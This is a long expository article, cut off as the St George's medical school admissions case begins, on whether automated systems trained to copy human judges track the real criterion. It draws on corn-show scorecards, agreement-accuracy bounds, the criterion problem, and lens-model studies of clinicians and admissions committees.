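# Whether automated systems that reproduce human decisions track the correct criterion

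## Matching people's decisions and finding the right answer

Many organisations use software to make or recommend decisions that people used to make alone, such as which applicants to interview, what grade to give an essay, and which patients to treat first. Developers often train these systems on past human decisions, then test how often the output matches what a person decided. A high match rate shows that the system reproduces human decisions, but not whether it finds what the people were looking for, such as applicants who will do the job well. Researchers encountered this problem long before computers, and one of the earliest cases concerns corn.

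### The corn shows

Around 1900, farmers in the American Midwest chose much of their seed by eye, and they competed at corn shows to bring the finest ears. According to the textbook *Corn and Corn-Growing* (Wallace and Bressman, 1923), the shows became popular about 1890 and peaked about 1910. The founders meant the prizes to go to corn likely to produce a heavy crop. Judges scored each ear using a card that assigned points to desirable features. In the central Corn Belt, the ideal ear was ten inches long and seven and a half inches around, with 18 to 22 tight rows of kernels that covered the tip and the rounded butt. In *Comment*, an essay on the history of corn breeding, Marcus writes that this scoring rested on the assumption that like produces like, so seed from the best-formed ears should give the most corn.

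Perry Holden, a scientist at Iowa State, was the card's leading advocate in Iowa. Henry A. Wallace, the co-author of the textbook and later vice president of the United States, tested Holden's method in 1904. He planted 33 of the finest ears available, each in its own row, and weighed the crop. Some rows yielded heavily and others almost nothing. From 1906 Iowa's extension service ran larger trials on county farms, intending to demonstrate Holden's method. Over the next seven years, the best-yielding corn did not fit Holden's description of good corn. Holden changed the weights on the card and, as Marcus recounts, sometimes blamed the judges for failing to follow it. Stricter judging would have made the judges agree more with the card and with one another, but it would not have made the card any better at predicting yield.

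The judging criteria had also changed. By about 1900 a show might attract hundreds of samples that scored almost equally on the original card, so judges began to distinguish entries by what Wallace and Bressman call "fancy points", such as a rough dent in the top of the kernel. In later field tests, smooth corn slightly outyielded rough corn.

Experiment stations meanwhile measured the relation between score and yield directly. Olson, Bull and Hayes (1918), in *Ear Type Selection and Yield in Corn*, used a card that gave 25 points for maturity, 20 for ear form, 20 for percentage of grain, 15 for resemblance to the variety, 10 for uniform kernels, and 5 each for tips and butts. They planted each scored ear in a separate row and compared its score with the row's yield. Across 314 ears of one variety, over eight seasons, the correlation between total score and yield was +0.119. (Correlations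 run from −1 to +1, and zero means no linear relationship.) The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in yield that goes with the score, about 1.4 percent. The correlation with yield was +0.098 for ear length and +0.006 for butt shape.

Those numbers probably understate how well the card would have predicted yield across all corn. The Minnesota station planted only ears that had passed an inspection and scored well, mostly between about 68 and 88 points, and a correlation shrinks when a sample covers a narrow part of the range. Comparisons of extremes avoid that problem, and Olson and colleagues review several. In Maine, seed from five excellent ears of sweet corn outyielded seed from five very poor ones by only 1.1 bushels an acre. In ten years of Ohio trials, seed from long ears outyielded seed from short ones by 1.39 bushels, but the experimenters thought identical seed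 might have produced a gap that large.

Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that of the features they measured on seed ears, only average circumference had any significant relation to yield. They concluded that neither a show judge nor a farmer could pick out high-yielding seed ears by looking at them, and that the points on the scorecard were "entirely for show purposes". The only remaining method was to plant the seed and measure its yield.

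A few breeders disagreed. Etheridge (1921), in *Characters Connected With the Yield of the Corn Plant*, cites an Illinois seedsman who believed after six years of study that the number of kernel rows and the size of the germ mattered, and a 1918 study that linked yield to the size of the ear and its trueness to type. But most of the studies Etheridge reviewed found no useful relation between such traits and yield. Etheridge's own data from Missouri also showed that seven very different types of seed ear produced plants with nearly the same average yield, after adjustment for soil.

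The card was plausible but failed, partly because the large, deep-kernelled ear it described is a good ear to feed to a pig. A farmer choosing seed needed to know how the ear's offspring would yield, and the ear shows little of that. Wind carries the pollen, so the farmer cannot know the male parent, and Wallace and Bressman add that most of what governs yield in a corn plant does not show in the shape of the ear or the type of kernel.

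Wallace had learned regression and correlation to study farm prices, as Kempthorne (1993) describes in *Henry Wallace and statistics*, and in 1923 he published an analysis of how experts rated corn. It drew on a 1917 study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears. Armstrong (2001) summarises the findings in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*. The experts largely agreed with one another. A formula that predicted a typical expert's ratings from the features of the ear (the next section explains the technique) correlated closely with the experts' ratings but only weakly with the actual yield. Its weights also showed that the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear.

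So a formula had copied the judges successfully but was nearly useless for predicting yield, which was the judges' purpose. However, Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own predictions were, so the evidence against the judges comes mainly from the scorecard trials. According to Etheridge, Hughes at first thought, based on a single season, that the features on the scorecard did track yield. A single season can mislead because the relation between score and yield varies from year to year. In the Minnesota trials it was clearly positive in two of the eight years, weakly positive in three, and absent or negative in three.

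Seed varied enough in yield that a better method of selecting it could make a difference. In Woodford County, Illinois, 120 farmers entered seed in a contest from 1919 to 1921 that was scored only on yield. Wallace and Bressman report that the winning strain beat the average entry by 6.6 bushels an acre and the worst by 17.1.

### The terms, in a hiring example

Hiring has the same structure. Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 applications for jobs as claims handlers. A committee of recruiters reads each application and votes to hire or reject the applicant. The company trains a system on the committee's past votes and wonders whether the system could replace the committee.

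The *criterion* is what the decision is meant to find or predict. In this company it is how well each applicant would do the job, and in the corn shows it was the yield of the seed. The *label* is the recorded answer that the system is trained to predict for each case. Here it is the committee's vote, and the training data doesn't record whether that vote was wise.

The company might prefer to train the system on something closer to the work, such as the rating a supervisor gives each new employee after a year. The rating is a *proxy*, a recorded stand-in for a criterion that is hard to measure. The answers the company treats as correct when it trains or tests the system are its *ground truth*. If it tests the system against the committee's votes, those votes are the ground truth, even if they are poor decisions.

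*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, the system's outputs match human judges' decisions. If the system and the committee give the same answer on 950 of the 1,000 applications, agreement is 95 percent. *Validity* is how closely a judgment or score matches the criterion. Researchers often express it as a correlation, for instance between the system's scores and the employees' later performance.

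*Reliability* is how far repeated judgments of the same case agree, whether or not they are right. The company could measure it by giving the same applications to a second committee, or to the same committee a month later. Low reliability is a sign of *noise*, which is variation caused by things unrelated to the applicant, such as the order in which the recruiters read the files. *Bias* is error in the same direction across cases, for example against applicants from one part of the city. Judgments can be highly reliable and still have any amount of bias. If every recruiter marks down applicants from the same neighbourhood, two committees will agree about them, as the experts in Hughes's study agreed about long ears.

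### How far agreement limits accuracy

Agreement gives some information about accuracy, and for yes-or-no decisions we can calculate exactly how much. Assume that each applicant either would or would not do the job well, so that every vote is right or wrong. (It is doubtful that some decisions, such as marking an essay, have a right answer apart from people's judgment, a problem discussed in a later section.) Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system agrees with the committee, and *c* the share in which the committee is right.

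The system can be right in two ways. It can agree with the committee when the committee is right, or disagree when the committee is wrong, because with only two possible answers the opposite of a wrong answer is the right one. Call the share of cases of agreement with a correct committee *x*. The committee is right in *c* of all cases, so the system disagrees with a correct committee in *c* − *x* of them. It disagrees in 1 − *a* of cases altogether, which leaves 1 − *a* − *c* + *x* in which it disagrees with a mistaken committee. Adding the two ways of being right gives

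accuracy = *x* + (1 − *a* − *c* + *x*) = 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*x*.

The system's accuracy now depends on *x*, which *a* and *c* limit but do not determine. The largest possible *x* is the smaller of *a* and *c*, since *x* is part of both. The smallest possible *x* is zero or *a* + *c* − 1, whichever is larger, since two shares of those sizes must overlap by at least that much. Putting these limits into the formula gives a lowest accuracy of |*a* + *c* − 1| and a highest accuracy of 1 − |*a* − *c*|. The vertical bars mean that a negative result is made positive.

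Suppose the committee is right about 760 of the 1,000 applicants, so that *c* is 0.76. A system with 95 percent agreement disagrees with the committee on 50 applicants. It is right about 710 applicants if the committee was right about all 50, and about 810 if the committee was wrong about all 50. A system with 80 percent agreement disagrees on 200 applicants and could be right about as few as 560 or as many as 960.

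| Agreement with the committee | Applicants on whom they differ | Accuracy if every difference is a new error | Accuracy if differences fall at random | Accuracy if every difference repairs an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 50 | 71% | 73.4% | 81% |
| 80% | 200 | 56% | 65.6% | 96% |
| 76% | 240 | 52% | 63.5% | 100% |

High agreement means the system's accuracy is close to the committee's, so it guarantees an accurate system only if the committee is accurate. In the bottom row, a system that is never wrong agrees with the committee on 76 percent of applicants, because it disagrees on each of the committee's 240 mistakes. A company that required 95 percent agreement before buying a system would reject this one.

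Low agreement with the committee does not show that a system is better either. A system that disagrees with the committee at random does worse than the committee, because most of its disagreements are on votes the committee got right. The system is more accurate only if the committee is wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree. The company therefore learns most from those cases, but it needs to know how the applicants would have performed. It usually does not know, because it has performance records only for the people it hired. This problem is called selective labels and is covered in a later section.

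When there are more than two possible answers, such as five grades, a system can disagree with a mistaken committee and still be wrong. The lower limit therefore falls to *a* + *c* − 1, or to zero if that is negative, while the upper limit stays the same.

A similar limit applies when researchers report correlations between scores. If a system's scores correlate with the judges' scores at *r*, and the judges' scores correlate with the criterion at *v*, the system's correlation with the criterion must lie within √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *v*²)) of the product *rv*. Most developers would call a system that correlates with its judges at 0.9 a success, but if the judges' scores correlate with the criterion at 0.3, the system's correlation with the criterion could be anything from about −0.15 to 0.69.

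### The criterion problem

All of this assumes that somebody could look up the right answer, but nobody can in hiring. Personnel psychologists call this the *criterion problem*. The insurance company ultimately wants everything a claims handler will contribute for as long as they stay, including sound decisions on claims, customers who renew their policies, help to colleagues, and perhaps good work as a branch manager ten years later. Psychologists call this the *ultimate criterion*. No one observes it, because much of it is still years away when the company has to decide, and parts of it are never recorded.

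So the company uses a stand-in, which can go wrong in two ways. *Deficiency* means that the measure leaves out part of the criterion. For example, the number of claims a handler closes each week doesn't reflect whether the settlements were fair. *Contamination* means that the measure is affected by things outside the criterion. A handler who happens to receive simple claims will close more of them without being more skilled. A measure can have both faults, as this one does.

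Supervisor ratings are the usual alternative to such counts. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, note that commercial employers often use managers' reviews as a proxy for future job performance. A supervisor can consider the difficulty of the claims and the quality of the settlements, which a weekly count doesn't measure. But supervisors see only some of the work, and their ratings may also reflect how much they like the employee or a wish to justify the hire.

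Ratings are also noisy, which limits how accurate a hiring system can appear when tested against them. Suppose two supervisors rate the same employees independently and their ratings correlate at 0.5. If the errors in the two sets are unrelated, each set can correlate with true performance at no more than the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A hiring system that predicted true performance perfectly would correlate at only 0.71 with one supervisor's ratings, and an evaluator who did not know about the noise would think the system mediocre.

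Contamination can instead inflate the correlation. Suppose the recruiters and supervisors both favour confident talkers, though confidence has nothing to do with handling claims. A system trained on the recruiters' votes will favour confident talkers too, so its scores will correlate with the supervisors' ratings. The company will take this as evidence that the system predicts performance, when it has in effect compared the recruiters' judgments with the supervisors'.

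Even a criterion that can be weighed, such as crop yield, takes work to measure. In the Iowa yield contest, which began in 1920, each strain was grown in at least five plots in each of three parts of the state, at a cost of about $20 a strain. Wallace and Bressman still wanted at least three years of results before trusting a ranking. Few employers collect fifteen independent ratings of any one person, which would match the contest's minimum number of plots per strain.

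### Five sources of error in a proxy

A company that trains a system on a proxy takes two steps, although it may notice only one. It chooses a recorded quantity to stand for the criterion, then builds a system to predict that quantity. Guerdan and colleagues call these steps measurement and prediction. The standard test of a machine-learning system compares its predictions with recorded results in cases held back from training, so it checks only the prediction step. It can't check the measurement step because the data don't record the criterion itself.

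They list five sources of error that can separate the proxy from the outcome that matters. In the hiring example:

- **Outcome measurement error:** the supervisor's rating differs systematically from how well the employee does the job.
- **Intervention effects:** the decision changes the outcome, as when the company trains the people it hires and they improve.
- **Selective labels:** the company sees the performance of the applicants it hired and never learns how the others would have done.
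- **Selection bias:** past recruiters favoured some kinds of applicant, so the performance records contain too many of those and too few of the rest.
- **Confounding:** something that the data omit, such as an applicant's manner in the interview, influenced both the decision to hire and the later performance.

Which of these apply depends on the label. Measurement error can arise with any label. The other four arise when the decision affects the outcome or determines who has one, as hiring does with later performance. A system trained to predict the committee's votes has a label for all 1,000 applicants, including those rejected. But any difference between the committee's judgment and how well the applicants would have done the job becomes measurement error, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

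Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on the measurement step, including a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which other researchers proposed for systems used in child welfare. Evaluators imagine a system that predicts the chosen label with perfect accuracy, then ask what would still worry them about using it. A system that predicted the committee's votes perfectly would repeat all 240 of the committee's mistakes.

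The company can also train the system on one proxy, such as supervisor ratings, and test it against others that should reflect the same criterion, such as customer complaints, audit results and the share of claims that a later reviewer reopens. Doing well on all of them is stronger evidence that the system tracks the criterion than doing well on the ratings alone. The check is most useful when the proxies have different faults. If the supervisor also decides which complaints go on file, for example, the complaints add little information to the ratings.

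## Models of clinicians and of an admissions committee

The formula fitted to the corn judges' ratings was an early use of a technique that psychologists began to use seriously in the 1950s. They fitted formulas to the judgments of clinicians, admissions staff and loan officers, and they often knew how accurate those people were. In many cases the formula was slightly more accurate than the person whose judgments it reproduced, although they had used no data on outcomes to build it.

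### Fitting a formula to a judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who talks to callers and judges how likely each one is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what a caller later did, so the centre can't work out statistically which facts about callers predict suicide. But it can record those facts, such as past attempts and access to a weapon, alongside the psychologist's judgments, and fit a formula that predicts the judgments from the facts.

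The insurance company that wants to hire claims handlers could do the same with a recruiter. Suppose the recruiter rates 200 applications from 1 to 10. For each application, the company writes down as numbers the facts that the recruiter saw, which psychologists call *cues*. Here they are years of experience, the score on an arithmetic test, and the average rating from the applicant's referees. The company then runs a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the recruiter's ratings. The result might be

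predicted rating = 1 + 0.2 × years + 0.04 × test score + 0.5 × referees' rating.

An applicant with five years of experience, a test score of 75 and a referees' rating of 4 gets a 7. The weights are the recruiter's *policy*. A company that replaces the recruiter with the formula is using a *model of the judge*. The older literature calls this "bootstrapping", a word that statisticians also use for an unrelated method. The company can do all of this without knowing how well any employee did the job.

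The formula can reproduce the recruiter's judgments without reproducing the thinking behind them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic". According to Goldberg, a decade of research had shown that for many clinical decisions, a simple weighted sum predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own earlier ratings of the same cases do.

A model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because it removes noise. A recruiter might give one applicant an 8 in the morning and give another with the same experience, test score and references a 6 in the afternoon, after reading several outstanding applications. A formula that models the recruiter's scores gives both a 7, which is more accurate on average.

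But the formula also discards some good judgment. The recruiter may rightly give less credit for long experience when the references are poor, but a weighted sum can't do that because it adds the same amount for each year of experience regardless of the references. Whether the model is more accurate than the recruiter depends on which of these two effects is larger.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg compared the two effects using an equation that psychologists had developed in 1964. It takes its name from Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, which treats a person as seeing the criterion indirectly, through cues. To use the equation, a researcher who does have outcomes fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the judge's ratings, and the other predicts the criterion. The equation is

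*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

and its terms are all correlations:

- ***r*ₐ** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion.
- ***R*ₑ** is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear formula for predicting it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues. (The *e* stands for environment.)
- ***R*ₛ** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge. It measures how closely the judge keeps to one set of weights. (The *s* stands for subject.)
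- ***G*** is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well the judge's policy matches the best one.
- ***C*** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from the policy tend to be in the right direction, either because the judge combines the cues in some valid way that a weighted sum misses or because the judge has useful information that the researcher did not record.

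The equation follows from how regression works. If the ratings and the criterion are each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, regression splits the criterion into a predicted part, with standard deviation *R*ₑ, and a remainder, with standard deviation √(1 − *R*ₑ²). It splits the judge's ratings the same way, with *R*ₛ in place of *R*ₑ. Neither remainder correlates with a weighted sum of the cues, so neither correlates with the other variable's predicted part. The correlation between judge and criterion is therefore the sum of *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ, which comes from the predicted parts, and the term that begins with *C*, which comes from the remainders.

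Now put the model in the judge's place. Its ratings are a weighted sum of the cues, so a linear formula predicts them perfectly and *R*ₛ is 1. That makes √(1 − *R*ₛ²) zero, and the second term disappears. The validity of the model is

*r*ₘ = *G* *R*ₑ.

Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives

*r*ₘ − *r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from a fixed policy. The second is the accuracy the model loses because some of those departures were useful. If the departures are pure noise, *C* is zero, and the model is more accurate than any inconsistent judge whose policy has some validity. If the judge is perfectly consistent, *R*ₛ is 1 and the two are equally accurate.

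Copying a judge does not change *G* or *R*ₑ. The cues determine *R*ₑ, and where they carry almost no information about the outcome, as with the shape of a seed ear, no set of weights will predict it well. *G* depends on the judge's policy, and the model has the same policy. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the value of a piece of information, a simulation of them will weight it wrongly too. If the recruiter tends to mark down applicants from one part of the city, and the applicant's address is among the cues, the formula will mark down every applicant from there, including those the recruiter would have treated fairly.

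### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the method on a task that had a criterion. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. The hospitals and clinics had diagnosed roughly half the patients as psychotic, meaning they had lost contact with reality, and the rest as neurotic, meaning they were emotionally disturbed but still in contact with it.

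Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only the 11 scores. Clinicians generally believed that the distinction lay in the pattern of the scores, with one score changing the meaning of another, so the task should have been hard for a simple formula.

Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores to get 29 models. He also averaged all the clinicians' ratings of each patient and modelled the averages.

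| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula for the diagnosis | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | 0.16 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

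The model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on in 86 percent of cases, though never by more than 0.07. A formula can look accurate on the data used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted the models to some of the patients and tested them on the others. The model still did better than the clinician in 86 percent of comparisons when it was fitted to half the patients, and in 72 percent when it was fitted to only 86 patients and tested on the other 775.

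The equation shows where the typical clinician lost accuracy. *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, so the validity of the model was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. *R*ₛ was 0.77, so inconsistency lowered the clinician's validity by 0.31 × 0.23, or about 0.07. *C* was 0.08, and useful departures from the policy raised the clinician's validity by about 0.045. The model's validity was therefore about 0.03 higher than the clinician's.

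A clinician with the best possible weights would have had a *G* of 1, and a model of that clinician would have scored 0.46. The clinicians' imperfect weights therefore lowered the model's score by 0.15, about five times as much as the model gained by being consistent. Most of the error in the clinicians' use of the scores came from their policies, which the model copied.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings also removes noise, because one clinician's random errors have little effect on an average of 29. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical model. A model of the average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because the average contained little noise to remove and the model discarded its useful departures from a weighted sum. Goldberg concluded that pooling judgments may generally improve accuracy more than modelling does. Pooling is expensive, though, since every clinician has to rate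 every patient. A hospital that couldn't afford this could model the average once and use the formula from then on, with slightly lower accuracy.

The hospital might instead want to model only its best clinician, and Goldberg looked for a way to identify that clinician without using the diagnoses. Consistency, measured by *R*ₛ, was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group average were about as accurate as that average, but models of clinicians who disagreed with it were either much more or much less accurate. Choosing clinicians for their agreement with colleagues would therefore have excluded the worst and some of the best.

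The criterion in this study was another clinical judgment, the hospitals' diagnoses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, notes that the hospitals made these diagnoses from more information than the questionnaire provided, which is a reason to trust them more than the 29 clinicians' ratings. But if the hospital staff had the same mistaken ideas about psychosis as the 29 clinicians, ratings based on those ideas would be scored as accurate.

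The test scores may also have influenced the diagnoses in four of the seven groups of patients. Goldberg marks only the other three as "uncontaminated", which normally means that the people who made the diagnosis had not seen the scores. In those three groups the typical clinician's validity was only 0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 in the remaining four. The typical model's validity was higher than the typical clinician's by 0.02 in the group of 77 patients and by 0.10 in the group of 42, but lower by 0.07 in the group of 181. The evidence that the models were better at detecting psychosis is therefore weaker than the overall figure of 86 percent suggests.

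### The Oregon admissions committee

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, applied the method to his own department's admissions in a 1971 study, which he described again in 1979. The study covered 111 students admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they felt they knew well enough, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Each student had an average of between five and six raters.

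The cues were each student's undergraduate grade average, the selectivity of their undergraduate college, and their score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised admissions test. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, while those of a model of the committee correlated at 0.25.

Dawes at first gave the same explanation as Goldberg: the committee followed sound principles but applied them unevenly, because its members got tired or had just read a very strong application. The model, he said, kept the principles and removed the unevenness. He quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong," in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

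He had realised that comparing the committee with a model of it could not show whether the committee's principles had any special value. Unlike the committee, the model is perfectly consistent, but so is any other formula. He needed to compare the committee's weights with weights that came from nobody's judgment, so he asked a research assistant to choose some at random.

The assistant first put the variables on a common scale, so that a point of grade average and a point on the GRE were comparable, and arranged each one so that a higher value should predict a better outcome. A computer then drew each weight at random from a normal distribution and dropped any minus sign. The assistant made 10,000 such formulas for each of several prediction tasks, including Goldberg's. Dawes also tried a formula that gives every variable the same weight.

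| Task | People | Models of the people | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Best weights for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, 80 judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same students' grades, 41 judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
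| Values of ellipses in a laboratory experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Formulas with random weights scored 0.39 on average in the admissions study, well above the model of the committee. The random formulas and the model were all perfectly consistent and used the same three variables, so the difference must come from the weights. The committee had combined test scores, grades and college selectivity less well than an average random combination would have. Making the committee consistent raised its score by 0.06, but equal weights would have raised it by 0.29.

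The lens model gives the same result. If *R*ₑ is 0.54, the score of the best weights, then *G* is about 0.46 (0.25 ÷ 0.54) for the committee's policy, about 0.72 for random weights, and about 0.89 for equal weights.

Random weights do well because changing the weights in a formula often changes its predictions very little. Suppose that two uncorrelated variables predict success, and that the first deserves twice the weight of the second. A formula that instead gives the second twice the weight of the first will still produce scores that correlate with the correct ones at 0.80. If the variables correlate with each other at 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the two sets of scores rises to 0.93.

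Equal weights do better still because they are the average of all the random formulas. One random formula gives too much weight to test scores and another too much to grades, and these errors cancel out in the average. In the admissions study, equal weights also did better than regression weights, which scored 0.38 when Dawes fitted them to some of the students and tested them on others. With few students, regression picks up chance patterns that do not recur.

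Random weights still depend on some human knowledge, because somebody chose the variables and knew that higher grades were a good sign. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival once Einhorn fitted a formula to the survival times. A model of the doctors' overall ratings would have reproduced judgments with almost no predictive value.

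The people in the ellipse experiment had better policies than the committee. They learned to estimate a value that the experimenters had calculated from the size, shape and greyness of each figure, and they saw the correct answer after every attempt. Models of their judgments scored 0.89, compared with 0.84 for random weights. By contrast, an admissions committee waits years to see how its choices turn out and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

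Only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none of the 80 Illinois judges did. These results count against the objection that the researchers may have picked poor judges. A university vice-president made a similar objection to Dawes, saying that the university could surely do better by getting better judges. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tested random weights against expert judgments in hiring. In three datasets covering 847 people in total, random weights that stayed the same from one candidate to the next reliably did better than the experts.

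The case against the Oregon committee itself is weaker than the table suggests. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to compare its ratings with the faculty's. With so few students, the committee's correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the correlation for equal weights.

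The study also has selective labels, because rejected applicants had no faculty ratings. If the committee had used its ratings well to turn away the weakest applicants, the study did not measure that. The narrower range of ratings among admitted students lowers the correlation, as it did for the Minnesota seed ears. Selection distorts the results for the formulas too, since an applicant with a poor test score probably got in only with good grades or some other strength.

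The criterion was faculty opinion, so the study tested how well one set of judgments by Oregon's psychologists predicted another. Dawes defends this criterion by arguing that professors' impressions largely determine what job a student gets after graduate school. That makes the ratings important to students, but it doesn't make them a measure of how good a psychologist someone will become.

### How often the model is more accurate

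In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the lens model with results from many studies to check whether models of judges are generally more accurate than the judges themselves. Camerer concluded that modelling "will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", and therefore thought that people could safely use it where outcomes are missing or vague, which is where they most need it.

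*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathers lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated with the criterion at 0.55, and models of the same people at 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the lens model equation implies.

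The model's advantage averaged 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. *C* was higher for experts, at 0.17 compared with 0.03, so experts more often had a good reason when they departed from a fixed policy. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise may let people use information in ways that a linear model can't capture.

The average of 0.64 probably exaggerates what an organisation could expect from modelling its own staff. More than 200 of the 259 tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues. Experimenters often designed these tasks so that a weighted sum of the cues captured all the useful information. The model's average advantage was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in field studies. Researchers also fitted and assessed the formulas on the same cases, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that a proper test requires new cases.

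*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only more realistic judgments and excludes studies in which people received feedback or had a chance to learn. Across 52 tasks, the average gain from modelling was 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The results table shows a gain in 35 tasks, no difference in six and a loss in 11, but the text gives 42 tasks in the model's favour.

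They also found a smaller gain for experts (0.03) than for novices (0.12). But the order reversed when they corrected a slightly smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems, with 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices, so the evidence on expertise is unsettled. The gain was 0.08 where the criterion was objective, such as a stock price, and 0.03 where it was somebody's opinion, as at Oregon. Only four tasks used an opinion as the criterion, too few to establish that modelling helps with such tasks.

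In some tasks, the models were no more accurate than the people they modeled. Models of four weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall were exactly as accurate as the forecasters. Models of the pathologists who rated Hodgkin's biopsies did no better than the pathologists. In a 1976 hiring study, 16 managers of life insurance agencies predicted which salesmen would succeed in their first year, and models of the managers were less accurate than the managers by 0.08. The managers may have noticed something that a weighted sum leaves out. The formulas may also have been unstable, since some fitted weights for 64 cues to at most 200 judgments.

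The best-known exception shows how much can depend on how researchers prepare the cues. In another 1976 study, Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 had gone bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, and their models 72 percent. Of the officers, 77 percent did better than their own models. Libby suggested that highly skilled people predicting a clear-cut outcome might have little to gain from modelling.

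Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. A linear formula fits such data badly because the extreme firms have too much influence on the weights. He rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, using the same judgments and bankruptcies. This time, 72 percent of the models did better than the loan officers they were based on. One ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

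*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested modelling on a much larger number of people. The researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate each month's average high temperature in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere. Participants received no feedback, but half could first choose a large American city and see its temperatures as a guide. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city and checked whether the curve was closer to the true temperatures than the estimates were. They had registered their analyses in advance.

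The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F, from 16.1°F, for people working without a guide and by 0.63°F, from 12.7°F, for those with one, or about a twentieth in each group. The improvement was largest for southern cities, and there was no clear improvement for American ones. Replacing each estimate with the average of those for the months before and after it worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from smoothing out noise. Seeing another city's temperatures reduced the average error much more, by 3.4°F.

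The participants were not professional forecasters, and estimating temperatures is only one kind of task. But the southern cities clearly show that smoothing a person's estimates does not correct their mistaken beliefs. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some participants did not know that the seasons are reversed there. If someone thinks Sydney's hottest month is July, the curve fitted to their estimates will also peak in July.

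## The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School

In the late 1970s St George's, a London medical school, built a program to imitate its selectors and then used it on real applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. It matched their decisions closely and, like the selectors, marked down women and people with non-European names.

### How Franglen wrote and tested the program

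Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and that about 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer. The first reading therefore largely determined who got an offer, and it took a lot of staff time.

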